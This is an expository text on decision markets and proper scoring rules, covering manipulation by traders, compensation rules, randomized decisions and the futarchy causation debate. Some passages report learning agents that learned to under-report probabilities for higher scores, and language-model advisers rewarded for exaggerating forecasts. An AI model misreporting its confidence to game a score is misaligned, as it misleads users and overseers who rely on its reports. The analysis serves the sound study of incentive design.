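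In this example the trader steers the company towards the more predictable investment, since 1/3 is further from one half than 2/5 is. A trader can also gain by steering a decision towards the less predictable option. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* describes a project manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance, while a trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80 per cent. B is the better choice and the easier one to predict, but A's is the only forecast the trader can improve. She therefore gains by pushing B's forecast below 70 per cent so that the manager hires A. Under the quadratic score she expects to earn 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 from correcting A's forecast, and the project's chance of finishing on time falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

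### Exaggeration that works against any score

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score pays extra for success, which keeps a single expert from steering the decision. This fails in a market because a trader receives the difference between two scores for the same outcome, so the extra payment cancels out. Othman and Sandholm prove that under MAX, every scoring rule lets some trader gain by exaggerating an inferior action's prospects. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites this proof as showing a universal form of manipulation, open to a trader who is fully informed and has no stake in the decision.

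A variant of an example from Chen and Kash shows how lying can pay. A trader believes that the first action has a 0.8 chance of success and the second a 0.7 chance. The market's forecasts are 0.8 and 0.4. For simplicity, her payment is the amount by which she reduces the squared error of the forecast for the action taken.

If the trader honestly raises the second forecast from 0.4 to 0.7, the decision maker still takes the first action, whose forecast she left alone, and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 0.81, the decision maker takes the second action. Her expected payment is then 0.3² − 0.11² = 0.078, because the old forecast was 0.3 too low and hers is 0.11 too high. The decision maker's chance of success drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

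Other scores change how much the forecaster can gain by misreporting, but can't rule out a gain. Suppose the second action is only slightly worse than the first and its current forecast is far too low. The forecaster then needs to exaggerate the second action's prospects only slightly to get it chosen. With any strictly proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, the penalty for exaggerating shrinks towards zero as the two actions become more alike, while the reward for correcting the low forecast does not.

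Chen and Kash call this manipulation safe. If later trades return the decision maker to the first action, the trader's payment is zero, because she never changed the forecast for that action. Lowering the forecast for the better action is riskier. In the energy example, if the company still invested in wind, the trader would be scored for moving an accurate forecast from 2/5 to 0, an expected loss of 0.32.

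However, exaggeration does less harm than talking down, at least under squared error. The trader profits from exaggerating only if the new forecast is closer to the truth than the old one, so the trader must overstate the inferior action by less than the market had understated it. This limits how much worse the chosen action can be. The harm from talking down has no such limit, because the false forecast for the better action is never scored.

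A wrong forecast can also persist. Suppose another trader with the same beliefs arrives after the exaggeration, when the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.81. If she corrects 0.81 to 0.7, the decision maker returns to the first action and she earns nothing for the correction. She also earns nothing if she leaves the forecasts alone, so she has no financial reason to correct the error.

Chen and Kash offer two reasons why real markets might do better than this. First, a trader whose beliefs differ slightly from both forecasts, say 0.79 and 0.69, expects to gain by correcting at least one of them. Second, a trader who is confident that the final forecasts will be right whatever she does has no influence over the decision that she could exploit, so an ordinary proper score gives her a reason to be honest. Neither reason applies to a trader who, like the one in the energy example, arrives just before the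 market closes and can decide the outcome by herself.

### Free lies and the motive to tell them

Two faults combine to reward lying in these examples. First, a forecast for an action that nobody takes is never tested, so the forecaster isn't penalized for lying about it. Second, rewarding accuracy makes the forecaster prefer some actions over others, regardless of how good they are for the decision maker. A single expert with a symmetric score prefers the more predictable action, while a trader in a market prefers the action whose forecast they can improve most.

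Either problem can occur without the other. For example, Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score gives a single expert no incentive to steer the choice of action, but it still leaves the forecasts for rejected actions untested.

Suppose the decision maker again chooses between actions A and B, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and still pays the expert by the logarithmic score, but now takes the action with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time. Either forecast may now be tested. An honest report has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.699 + 0.1 × 0.756 = 0.705. If the expert instead reports 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, the decision maker takes B 90 per cent of the time. The expert scores an average of 0.756 when the decision maker takes B and 0.631 when the decision maker takes A, for an expected score of 0.743. Lying now lowers the expert's average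 score when A is taken, but it still raises the expected score overall, unless the decision maker also divides each score by the probability that the decision rule gave to the action taken.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) attributes the difficulty of designing proper incentives to the forecasts that go untested because they concern events that never take place. A learning program can also come to misreport in this setting. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes simulations in which software agents adjusted their reports to earn higher scores in a decision market. (In a *contextual bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly sees a situation, takes an action and finds out only what that action earned.) With a single agent and a deterministic decision rule, the agent learned either to report accurately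 or to selectively report probabilities below the accurate ones, depending on its starting parameters.

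## Which conditions decide whether a decision loss rewards misreporting

Both sets of proofs are correct because they apply to different arrangements. The flood forecaster shares the household's losses, whereas the doctor wants the patient to recover but pays the expert for accuracy.

Four conditions decide whether a misreport can pay:

- The user of the forecast acts optimally for the loss that determines the forecaster's score.
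- The action doesn't change the outcome, or someone learns what the untried actions would have led to.
- The forecaster has no other stake in the choice.
- The forecaster is able to state its belief.

### A household with the wrong threshold

Suppose protection still costs 1 and a flood still costs 5, but the household now protects itself only if the reported chance is at least 0.5, even though protection lowers its expected loss whenever the chance is above 0.2. If a forecaster believes the chance is 0.3 and reports it, the household stays unprotected and its expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Reporting 0.5 or more reduces the loss to 1. Misreporting is strictly better for every belief between 0.2 and 0.5.

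Adding a strictly proper loss makes the honest report the only best one when the household acts optimally, but not here. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.49 lowers its expected decision loss by 0.49 × 5 − 1 = 1.45 if it reports 0.5, while its expected squared error rises by only 0.01² = 0.0001. If the decision loss has any positive weight, misreporting lowers the expected combined loss for some beliefs just below 0.5.

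The lie helps the household if a flood costs it 5. But suppose a flood costs it only 2, so that 0.5 is the right threshold, and whoever set up the score entered 5 by mistake. The forecaster has the same incentive to report 0.5, but the household now pays 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6.

People often respond to forecasts in ways that no simple threshold describes. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people questions such as which city a photograph showed, then gave them "AI" advice that was actually the average answer of earlier participants. The advice was right about 80 per cent of the time, but participants changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers modelled these reactions and calculated how to display the advice's confidence so that people's final answers would be as accurate as possible. Overstating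 the confidence worked better than showing it accurately, both in simulations and with new participants. Training a predictor on the accuracy of such people's final answers would therefore reward it for exaggerating. The researchers acknowledge that such a display can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

Understating confidence can help too. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, with help from a network that was 94 per cent accurate. Participants who saw overly cautious probabilities from the network were better calibrated when they later worked without it, while those who saw well-calibrated probabilities did not improve. The experiment measured what people learned but did not measure the losses from their decisions.

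Researchers can create a mismatch by rewarding participants under one rule and judging them under another. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. In the other 29, a participant who seemed to use the wrong threshold may have used the right one for a different loss.

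Software can also alter a forecast before anyone acts on it. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) examines price forecasts for batteries that buy electricity at low prices and sell it at high ones. The profit depends on the difference between prices, so training on profit does little to correct the overall level of the predictions. Suppose the real prices are 6 and 10, and the model predicts 10 and 14. The battery still buys in the first hour and sells in the second, earning 4, the same as with an honest forecast, so the score neither rewards nor discourages the inflated one. If the market has a price cap of 10 and the software cuts the predictions to 10 and 10, the average error falls from 4 to 2, but the battery doesn't trade because the predicted prices are equal, and it earns nothing. An honest forecast would have passed through the cap unchanged and still earned 4.

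### When the action changes the result

A single forecast may have no correct value if people act on it. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Distancing prevents the infections, which are otherwise certain, so every forecast turns out wrong. The problem disappears if the officials ask for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, because the correct value of each doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports.

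The forecaster still needs a reason to answer honestly. Suppose the drug has a 0.5 chance of success and surgery has a 0.25 chance, and the doctor chooses the treatment with the higher reported chance. The doctor pays the forecaster 1 if the chosen treatment succeeds and nothing if it fails, regardless of how accurate the forecasts are.

| Report for the drug | Report for surgery | Treatment | Expert's expected payment |
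|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | Drug | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Drug | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Drug | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Surgery | 0.25 |

The expert has no reason to steer the doctor towards surgery, but also no reason to report the right numbers. Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right about every action that might occur. The report (0.9, 0.1) scores as well as the truth, but it is not observationally correct because it is wrong about the drug, which is the one treatment the doctor will use.

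The proof from the flood example covers this payment if we redefine the outcome as a pair consisting of what would happen with the drug and what would happen with surgery. The doctor's choice determines which half anyone sees, but it doesn't change either half. The doctor chooses the treatment with the highest expected payment under the report, so the expert can't expect to earn more by misreporting than by being honest.

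That proof does not cover an expert paid for accuracy, because the treatment most likely to succeed may not be the one with the highest expected accuracy score. If the doctor always chose the treatment with the most predictable outcome, the expert could not gain by misreporting, but many patients would get the wrong treatment. The incentive to manipulate accuracy scores, like the one created by the household's wrong threshold, arises because the decision maker pursues one goal and scores the forecaster on another.

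If the results of all the actions become known, the decision maker can also reward accuracy safely. Traffic records show how long both roads took, whichever one the driver used, so the driver can apply a strictly proper score to both forecasts. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proves a similar result for recommendations. If an adviser is scored on the value of the action it recommends, whether or not the client follows the advice, and that value comes from a record the adviser's report can't affect, the adviser can do no better than to recommend the action it thinks best.

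A loss can reward misreporting when the forecast influences how the outcome is recorded. Della Penna considers language models that give paid advice and evaluators that might read the advice before judging the outcome. Suppose an evaluator would call a project a success half the time, but would do so 60 per cent of the time after reading a forecast of 0.6. The adviser's expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24 if it reports 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the loss rewards exaggeration even though the project is no better.

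### A forecast that works as an instruction

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Suppose a model turns each patient's record into two forecasts, one per treatment, and a hospital gives the treatment with the higher forecast. The model and the hospital's rule together form a policy because they assign a treatment to each record. If engineers train the model only on whether patients recover, its forecasts affect the training score only through the treatments they lead to. The training is therefore a search for a good policy, and nothing in it makes the forecasts probabilities of recovery.

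Such misreporting does no harm as long as the hospital uses the numbers only to pick a treatment. But a patient who reads (0.02, 0.01) would conclude that she is very unlikely to recover, when the drug works half the time. A patient with different priorities could also choose the wrong treatment. Suppose she would give up a 0.3 chance of recovery to avoid the drug's side effects. She should choose surgery, because the drug is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to her and surgery is worth 0.25. If the model reports (0.9, 0.1), she will compare 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 with 0.1 and take the drug.

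### When the forecaster prefers one of the actions

A forecaster may care about the decision even when the decision can't affect the event. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

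Suppose the hall costs 0.4 and rain on a ceremony in the park would cost 1, so the mayor hires the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.4. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.3 and receives the quadratic score, plus 0.1 if the mayor hires the hall. Reporting 0.3 honestly gives an expected score of 0.58. Reporting 0.4 lowers the expected score to 0.56 but adds the 0.1, for a total of 0.66.

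Boutilier's remedy, a *compensation rule*, subtracts the forecaster's private benefit from the payment:

payment = S(p, i) − b(a(p), i)

S is a proper score, a(p) is the action the mayor takes after report p, and b(a, i) is the forecaster's private benefit from action a when outcome i occurs. The deduction cancels the private benefit, so the forecaster gets S(p, i) in total. Reporting 0.4 now earns 0.56, while reporting honestly earns 0.58. Boutilier proves that every proper payment has this form, and that the payment is strictly proper exactly when S is. Frongillo and Kash list this result among the variants of the standard theorem on convex functions.

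The mayor can keep her threshold secret if she promises to deduct the benefit of whichever action she takes. Without that promise, a forecaster with a rough idea of the secret threshold may still gain by lying.

Paying experts this way may be expensive. If the forecaster expects the mayor to hire the hall anyway, he might prefer to say nothing and avoid the deduction. He is guaranteed to take part only if, whatever he believes, his expected total from an honest report is at least as high as his benefit from his favourite action. If his interests match the mayor's, no payment is needed. Boutilier notes that in this case the only misreports that leave him no worse off are those that don't change her decision, as with the flood forecast.

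The mayor also has to know what the forecaster wants. Suppose she knows each of the forecaster's private benefits to within a range of width δ. Boutilier proves that the forecaster can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or at most δ if the mayor always uses the same point in each range, such as the lower end.

A small mistake about the benefit can allow a large misreport. Suppose the mayor deducts 0.08 when the true benefit is 0.1, so the forecaster still gains 0.02 if the mayor hires the hall. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.4 with a belief of q lowers the forecaster's expected score by 2(0.4 − q)², which is less than 0.02 whenever q is between 0.3 and 0.4. A mistake of 0.02 about the benefit therefore leads to misreports of up to 0.1. Boutilier's general bound on the size of a misreport also grows with the square root of δ. Multiplying the score by four would halve the largest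 misreport in this example, to 0.05.

The forecaster misreports only beliefs near the mayor's threshold, where the two venues have almost the same expected cost, so she loses at most 0.1 in this example. Boutilier therefore suggests a score that penalizes misreports most heavily near thresholds, especially where the wrong action would harm the decision maker most.

Della Penna combines outside interests with biased evaluation in a single condition. Let D be the most that an adviser could gain from influencing the decision, L the difference between its highest and lowest possible payments, and ε the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ from what it would be with an independent evaluator. The adviser does best by reporting honestly if every misreport would lower its expected payment from an independent evaluator by more than D + 2Lε. Multiplying all payments by ten makes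 the loss from misreporting ten times as large, so large enough payments can outweigh any fixed D. But it also multiplies L by ten, so larger payments can't make up for a biased evaluator. The condition can only hold if reports come in distinct steps, because a slight misreport under a smooth score barely lowers the expected payment.

### When the model cannot express the truth

The proofs don't cover a model that can't produce the honest report. Suppose a barometer has three equally common readings, and the model must place its three flood forecasts on a straight line. The household again protects itself when the forecast is above 0.2.

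| Barometer reading | True chance of a flood | Line with the lowest squared error | A line with the lowest decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Low | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Household's average loss | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

No straight line passes through all three true chances, so any line contains errors, and the choice of loss determines where they fall. The line that minimizes squared error leads the household to buy unnecessary protection on days with a middle reading. The line in the last column leads to the right decision every day, but gives a chance of 0.3 on days when the true chance is 0.7. Its average squared distance from the true chances is 0.0575, compared with 0.02 for the line that minimizes squared error.

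Decision losses push errors to where they do little harm. Raeth and Ludwig describe how a decision loss concentrates the training signal on the costly part of a forecast, which differs between days with low and high wind. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) explains that the direction of errors also matters. Missing a frost may cost a farmer more than protecting crops unnecessarily, so a bias towards missed frosts raises costs more than the opposite bias. If engineers train a model on those costs and it is not flexible enough to avoid bias, it will therefore tend to overstate the risk of frost.

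A more flexible model could avoid these errors, but the loss would still reward it for reporting 0.5 to the household with the wrong threshold.

### Verdicts for each arrangement

A loose score is one that is proper but not strictly proper. In every row except the last, the forecaster can report any probabilities.

| Arrangement | Condition that fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event; one user with a few actions acts optimally for the scored loss | None | Proper but loose |
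| Outside event; average loss of optimal users whose thresholds cover all probabilities | None | Strictly proper |
| Outside event; user applies the wrong threshold | Optimal action | Improper |
| Action changes the result; decision maker maximizes success and pays for the success of the chosen action | Untried results unknown | Proper but loose |
| Action changes the result; decision maker maximizes success and pays for the accuracy of the chosen action's forecast | Untried results unknown; optimal action for the score | Improper |
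| Action changes the result; strictly proper score for every action's forecast | None, if all results become known | Strictly proper |
| Outside event; strictly proper score, but the forecaster prefers one action | No other stake | Improper |
| The same, with the forecaster's exact private benefit deducted | None, after the deduction | Strictly proper |
| Model cannot produce the honest forecast | Ability to state the belief | No verdict applies; the loss decides where the errors fall |

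## Choosing at random so that every forecast can be tested

An expert paid for accuracy can report anything about a treatment that the doctor will never use. The doctor can change this by choosing partly at random, so that surgery sometimes goes ahead even when the drug looks better. Any forecast could then be tested, but the expert may still have a motive to influence the choice. In the earlier example, the decision maker took the action with the higher forecast only 90 per cent of the time, and the expert still gained by lying. In 2011 Chen and colleagues found a way to pay forecasters that deals with both problems.

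### Why every action needs a chance

A decision rule has *full support* if it gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. A company that makes the better-looking investment 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time has such a rule. MAX doesn't have full support, and neither does a rule that drops any action with a forecast below 0.1.

Chen and colleagues (2014) prove that no decision market can be strictly proper without full support. The same argument ruled out strictly proper scores for rules that never choose at random. If the final forecasts lead the company to give solar energy no chance of being chosen, two traders who disagree only about solar expect the same payment from any given report, so no score can make the honest report the single best one for each of them.

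The guarantee therefore fails if even one possible set of final forecasts leads the company to rule out even one action. In a market, another trader may produce those forecasts. For example, one trader can correct the solar forecast today, and a later trader can push it so low that the company rules solar out.

### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

Full support isn't sufficient unless the payment also takes account of how likely each action was. Let d(a) be the probability that the decision maker gives to action a after seeing the final forecasts, and let s be any strictly proper score. If the decision maker takes action a and outcome i follows, Chen and colleagues pay the forecaster

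s(p(a), i) / d(a)

where p(a) is the forecast for action a. A score for an action that had a 5 per cent chance counts twenty times over, while a score for one that had a 95 per cent chance counts 1.05 times.

To find the expected payment, multiply the payment for each action by the chance of that action and add up the results. The probability d(a) appears once as the chance of taking the action and once as the divisor, so it cancels:

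Σ d(a) × [expected score of p(a)] / d(a) = Σ [expected score of p(a)]

The sum runs over all actions. Each forecast now contributes its full expected score, however unlikely its action is to be chosen, so the forecaster does best by reporting its belief about every action. The choice probabilities no longer appear in the sum, so the forecaster gains nothing on average by changing them.

This removes the gain from lying in the example with the 90 per cent rule. The expert believed that the actions had success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and gained by reporting 0.24 instead of 0.5. With the division, an honest report has an expected payment of 0.699 + 0.756 = 1.455, and the lie lowers it to about 1.39.

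Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the question's mark by that chance. A student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole test. Statisticians call this method *inverse-probability weighting*.

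In the solar and wind example, the market's current forecasts were a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the last trader believed 1/3 and 2/5. Under MAX she earned nothing by being honest and 2/9 by reporting that wind had no chance of profit. The same weighting removes this incentive to misreport if the company makes the investment with the higher forecast with 95 per cent probability and the other with 5 per cent, and divides each quadratic score by the probability of the investment being scored.

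| | Honest report | Calls wind hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Final forecasts (solar, wind) | 1/3, 2/5 | 1/3, 0 |
| Chance of investing in solar | 5% | 95% |
| Expected payment for the solar forecast | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Expected payment for the wind forecast | 0 | −0.32 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.10 |

If she is honest, the company probably invests in wind and pays her nothing. But 5 per cent of the time it invests in solar, and she then receives 20 × 2/3 = 13.3 if solar makes a loss, or pays 13.3 if it makes a profit. She thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so she expects to gain 0.05 × (2/3 − 1/3) × 13.3 = 2/9 from solar. If she calls wind hopeless, she still expects 2/9 from solar, but the company may now test her false forecast for wind. She would then pay 25.6 if wind made a profit and receive 6.4 if it made a loss. She believes wind has a 2/5 chance of making a profit, so with a 5 per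 cent chance of a test, she expects to lose 0.32 on wind.

### The general formula

Dividing an ordinary score is the simplest solution, but there are others. Chen and colleagues prove that a combination of decision rule and score is strictly proper for a market exactly when the rule has full support and the score has the form

S(P, a, i) = G(P) − Σ G′(b, j)P(b, j) + G′(a, i)/d(a)

P is the table of forecasts, with a probability P(b, j) for each outcome j of each action b. The sum runs over the whole table. G is a strictly convex function of the table, and G′(a, i) is its slope in the direction of P(a, i). Apart from the division by d(a), this is the formula for ordinary scoring rules. The theorem requires that the honest report be best whatever the final choice probabilities are, and that expected scores not depend on those probabilities. Frongillo and Kash treat scores for decisions as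 one case of their general theorem on convex functions.

For example, let every action either succeed or fail, and let G be the sum of the squared success probabilities. If p(a) is now the reported chance that action a succeeds, the forecaster receives

success: 2p(a)/d(a) − [p(1)² + p(2)² + …]

failure: −[p(1)² + p(2)² + …]

The expected payment is the sum of the squared beliefs minus the squared distance between forecasts and beliefs, as with the quadratic score in weather forecasting. In this version, only the reward for success depends on the action taken. The rule always subtracts the square of each forecast, so even an untested forecast affects the payment.

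The rule can be slightly looser for a single expert than for a market. Chen and Kash give an example in which the decision maker picks each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the expert reports 0.5 for the drug and 0.25 for surgery, the doctor uses the drug two times out of three. The term 2p(a)/d(a) is then 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5 for either treatment, so no payment becomes very large. If the expert reports 0 for surgery, the doctor never operates, but the score remains strictly proper. An expert who believes 0.5 and 0.25 expects a score of 0.3125 from reporting honestly and 0.25 from lowering the surgery figure to 0.

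The exception works because any forecast above 0 for surgery can be tested. Chen and colleagues prove that such exceptions are always rare, in that the reports that exclude some action form a *nowhere dense* set: any region of possible reports, however small, contains a smaller region in which every action has a chance of being chosen. If we plot the two forecasts as a point in a square, the exceptions in the example lie on two of its edges. They are of little practical use, and this rule lowers the patient's chance of recovery from 0.5 with the drug to 0.417, because the doctor operates a third of the time.

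### Who needs to know the rule, and who might still mislead

Traders in a market don't know the final choice probabilities when they make their forecasts, because later trades may change them. They don't need to, since the probabilities cancel out whatever their values are. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decision maker need not announce a rule in advance. It can choose the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, as long as the traders trust it to keep every probability above zero and divide the scores by them.

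It is hard for traders to verify that a company chose at random. If the company says it gave solar a 5 per cent chance and then invests in wind, traders see what they would have seen if solar had no chance. The company could link the choice to a public lottery draw, and traders could then check that it followed the draw.

As in ordinary prediction markets, the guarantee doesn't cover traders who plan to trade again. Chen and colleagues extend some results about such traders to decision markets. If traders' information about solar has no bearing on wind, and vice versa, the weighted market offers the same incentives as two separate prediction markets whose results both become known. Under standard game-theoretic assumptions, the forecasts then come to reflect everything the traders know as trading continues. But information about future electricity prices bears on both investments, and Chen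 and colleagues leave that case open.

### The price of exploration

*Exploration* here means the probability that the decision maker gives to actions that look worse. At 5 per cent exploration, the company's chance of making a profit is 0.95 × 2/5 + 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.397, a third of a percentage point lower than the 0.4 it would have if it always chose wind. The trader's lie under MAX reduced the chance by twenty times as much, because it made the company choose solar with certainty.

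Choosing at random does more harm when the actions differ more in how well they work. If one treatment works 90 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time, giving the worse one to a random 5 per cent of patients lowers the recovery rate from 90 to 85.6 per cent, which means 44 fewer recoveries per thousand patients. The harm also grows with the number of actions. If a manager has ten candidates and gives each of the nine weaker ones a 5 per cent chance of being hired, the best candidate gets the job only 55 per cent of the time.

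Less exploration means fewer bad choices but larger payments when they happen. The figures below are for an honest trader in the energy example.

| Chance of investing in solar | Company's chance of making a profit | Payment if the company invests in solar and it makes a loss | Standard deviation of the trader's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.367 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.387 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 0.397 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
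| 1% | 0.399 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.400 | 666.7 | 21.1 |

The trader's expected payment is 2/9 in every row. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability of choosing any action approaches zero. They also calculate the minimum probability that each action needs under a given budget. Payments are divided by the probability of the chosen action, so this minimum is the most that the decision maker could owe before that division, divided by the budget. In the example, the most it could owe for solar before the division is 2/3, so a company with a budget of 10 must give solar a probability of at least 6.7 per cent. If the minimum probabilities of all the actions add up to more than 1, the company can't afford any rule. Otherwise it should give all the remaining probability to the best action, because the company's average payments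 to traders don't depend on the rule.

The decision maker could instead shrink all the payments. Dividing them by twenty would reduce the 13.3 to 0.67, but it would also reduce the expected penalty for calling wind hopeless from 0.32 to 0.016. A trader with even a small outside interest in solar might accept that penalty.

The theorems assume that traders care only about their average payment, but few people are indifferent between a sure 0.22 and a small chance of winning or losing 13.3. Risk aversion therefore restores some of the incentive to steer the company's decision. If the trader reports 0.33 for wind, just below her figure for solar, the company invests in solar 95 per cent of the time, and the standard deviation of her payment falls from 3.0 to 0.9. Her average payment falls by only 0.01, so a trader who dislikes risk may well misreport.

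Decision makers also seem unlikely to keep a promise to explore. Once the market closes, the company has its forecasts and gains nothing more by investing in solar. A manager who knows which of two developers is faster would have to hire the slower one whenever the draw required it. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and doubt that anyone will use decision markets in practice without a more credible mechanism. If traders expect the company to ignore the draw, they have the same incentives as in a market that uses MAX, and the trader who calls wind hopeless can again expect a profit.

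A decision maker can more easily show traders that it sometimes chooses at random if it faces the same kind of choice thousands of times than if it decides only once, as a board does with a merger. It can make the random choice a routine, and traders can check its record to see whether it took the option it would otherwise have rejected in roughly 5 per cent of cases.

### Trading shares instead of reporting probabilities

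Large scores create a practical problem, because a trader who makes a forecast worse owes the decision maker money. The honest trader in the energy example would need to set aside 13.3 to cover a loss she thinks has less than a 2 per cent chance of happening. Most prediction markets avoid this by selling shares. A share pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, so buyers cannot lose more than they paid. Someone who thinks the event has a 0.3 chance will pay up to 30 cents for a share.

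*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts these shares to random decisions. The market sells a separate share for each combination of action and outcome, such as investing in solar and making a loss. If both happen, the share pays $1 divided by the probability of the action. If the company has a 5 per cent chance of choosing solar, the solar share pays $20. A trader who believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of making a loss values it at 0.05 × 2/3 × $20 = 67 cents, so its price can still serve as a forecast. If the company invests in wind, she loses what she paid, whereas Hanson's voided markets would have refunded her.

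Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders can expect the same average payoff as in the scoring-rule market if and only if the shares pay out in this way, but the risks differ. Their numerical example has two actions, the market uses the logarithmic score, and every forecast starts at 0.5. A trader pays 2.05 for two shares in the success of the first action and one in the failure of the second. Her purchase moves the forecast chance of success to 0.88 for the first action and 0.27 for the second. The table gives the largest possible losses if the decision maker then takes the first action with 95 per cent probability.

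| | Trader's largest loss | Market creator's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Shares | 2.1 | 17.9 |

With shares, the trader can lose at most the price she paid, whatever the decision rule. The market creator now bears the risk instead, since it must pay 20 if the decision maker takes the second action and it fails. Because traders may buy any number of shares, the creator can't know its largest loss in advance.

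Wang and Pfeiffer also describe how to transfer the risk to an outside insurer. If a trader buys one share in every outcome of solar, she pays $1 and leaves the forecast unchanged. She gets $20 back if the company invests in solar and nothing if it doesn't, so the bundle is a bet on the company's choice. An insurer could take the opposite side of enough of these bets to cap the market creator's losses at a known amount, probably for a fee. The company could then explore less often. But if the exploration rate is one in a thousand, somebody must still be able to pay $1,000 per share.

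Shares are also more familiar to traders. Wang and Pfeiffer cite laboratory experiments by Jian and Sami in which ordinary prediction markets performed about equally well with shares and with scoring rules. They wrote that, as of 2021, nobody had made that comparison for decision markets.

### Whether prices measure what an action causes

The theorems assume that traders forecast what each action would lead to. In a market with refunds, traders instead have to forecast what will happen on the occasions when the decision maker takes the action. The two forecasts can differ if the decision maker acts on information that the traders don't have. Bloggers and economists argued in 2025 over how much this matters for *futarchy*, Hanson's name for government by decision markets.

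In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that conditional markets can't guide decisions because their prices measure correlation rather than causation. Suppose a company would do slightly better with a new chief executive, and its chair is rumoured to hate the current one enough to wreck the company. If the chair fires the chief executive, the rumour is probably true, so traders will expect a low share price after a firing even though the firing itself would help. The price estimates P(A | B), the chance of A when we observe B, but the board needs P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone brings B about.

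Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. The organizer will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per share if it lands heads, and refund holders of the other coin's shares. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B if others may find out which way it lands before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and she will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

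Bolton Bailey tested this in an actual market, revealing the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. According to Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A before the announcement, although everyone knew A was more likely to land heads. By the close, the prices matched the true chances. A commenter on Dynomight's post gives a reason to expect less distortion near the decision: buyers overpay only while they can count on other people's trades to cancel a bad bet, and a buyer whose own purchase will cause the flip has no such protection.

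The distortion can still last until the decision if nobody knows when the market will close. In another version that Hanson discusses, each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that someone reveals the nature of coin B. Until either happens, a share in B is worth about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organizer flips the wrong coin. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic a share in a trick coin with a 45 per cent chance of landing heads would be worth 62 cents, still more than a share in coin A.

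Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He attributes this to decision selection bias, which he had illustrated much earlier with information that arrives between the pricing and the decision. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the decision maker can open a new market each time, with waiting as one of the options. He adds that prices conditional on random decisions would also avoid the bias.

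The disagreement is partly about what each side claims. When Dynomight asked whether prices converge on the causal probability, Hanson argued only that the bets and the advice should use the same kind of probability. He took no position on which kind decisions require.

Dynomight also states a theorem that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs. Its proof assumes that the organizer cancels all bets if the final price is below some cut-off. Two traders who agree about everything that happens above the cut-off, but disagree about what would happen below it, then expect the same payouts and make the same bids. This argument is similar to the proof that a decision market needs full support, and the theorem doesn't apply to a market that gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices. Dynomight accepts that other market designs can recover causal effects,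 but warns that "none are free".

Random choice doesn't correct the coin prices if the market still gives refunds. Suppose the organizer flips the higher-priced coin with a probability of 95 per cent, after everyone has learned the nature of coin B. The organizer will probably flip B if it always lands heads, and probably won't if it always lands tails. When the organizer does flip B, it lands heads 96 per cent of the time, so a share with a refund is worth 96 cents.

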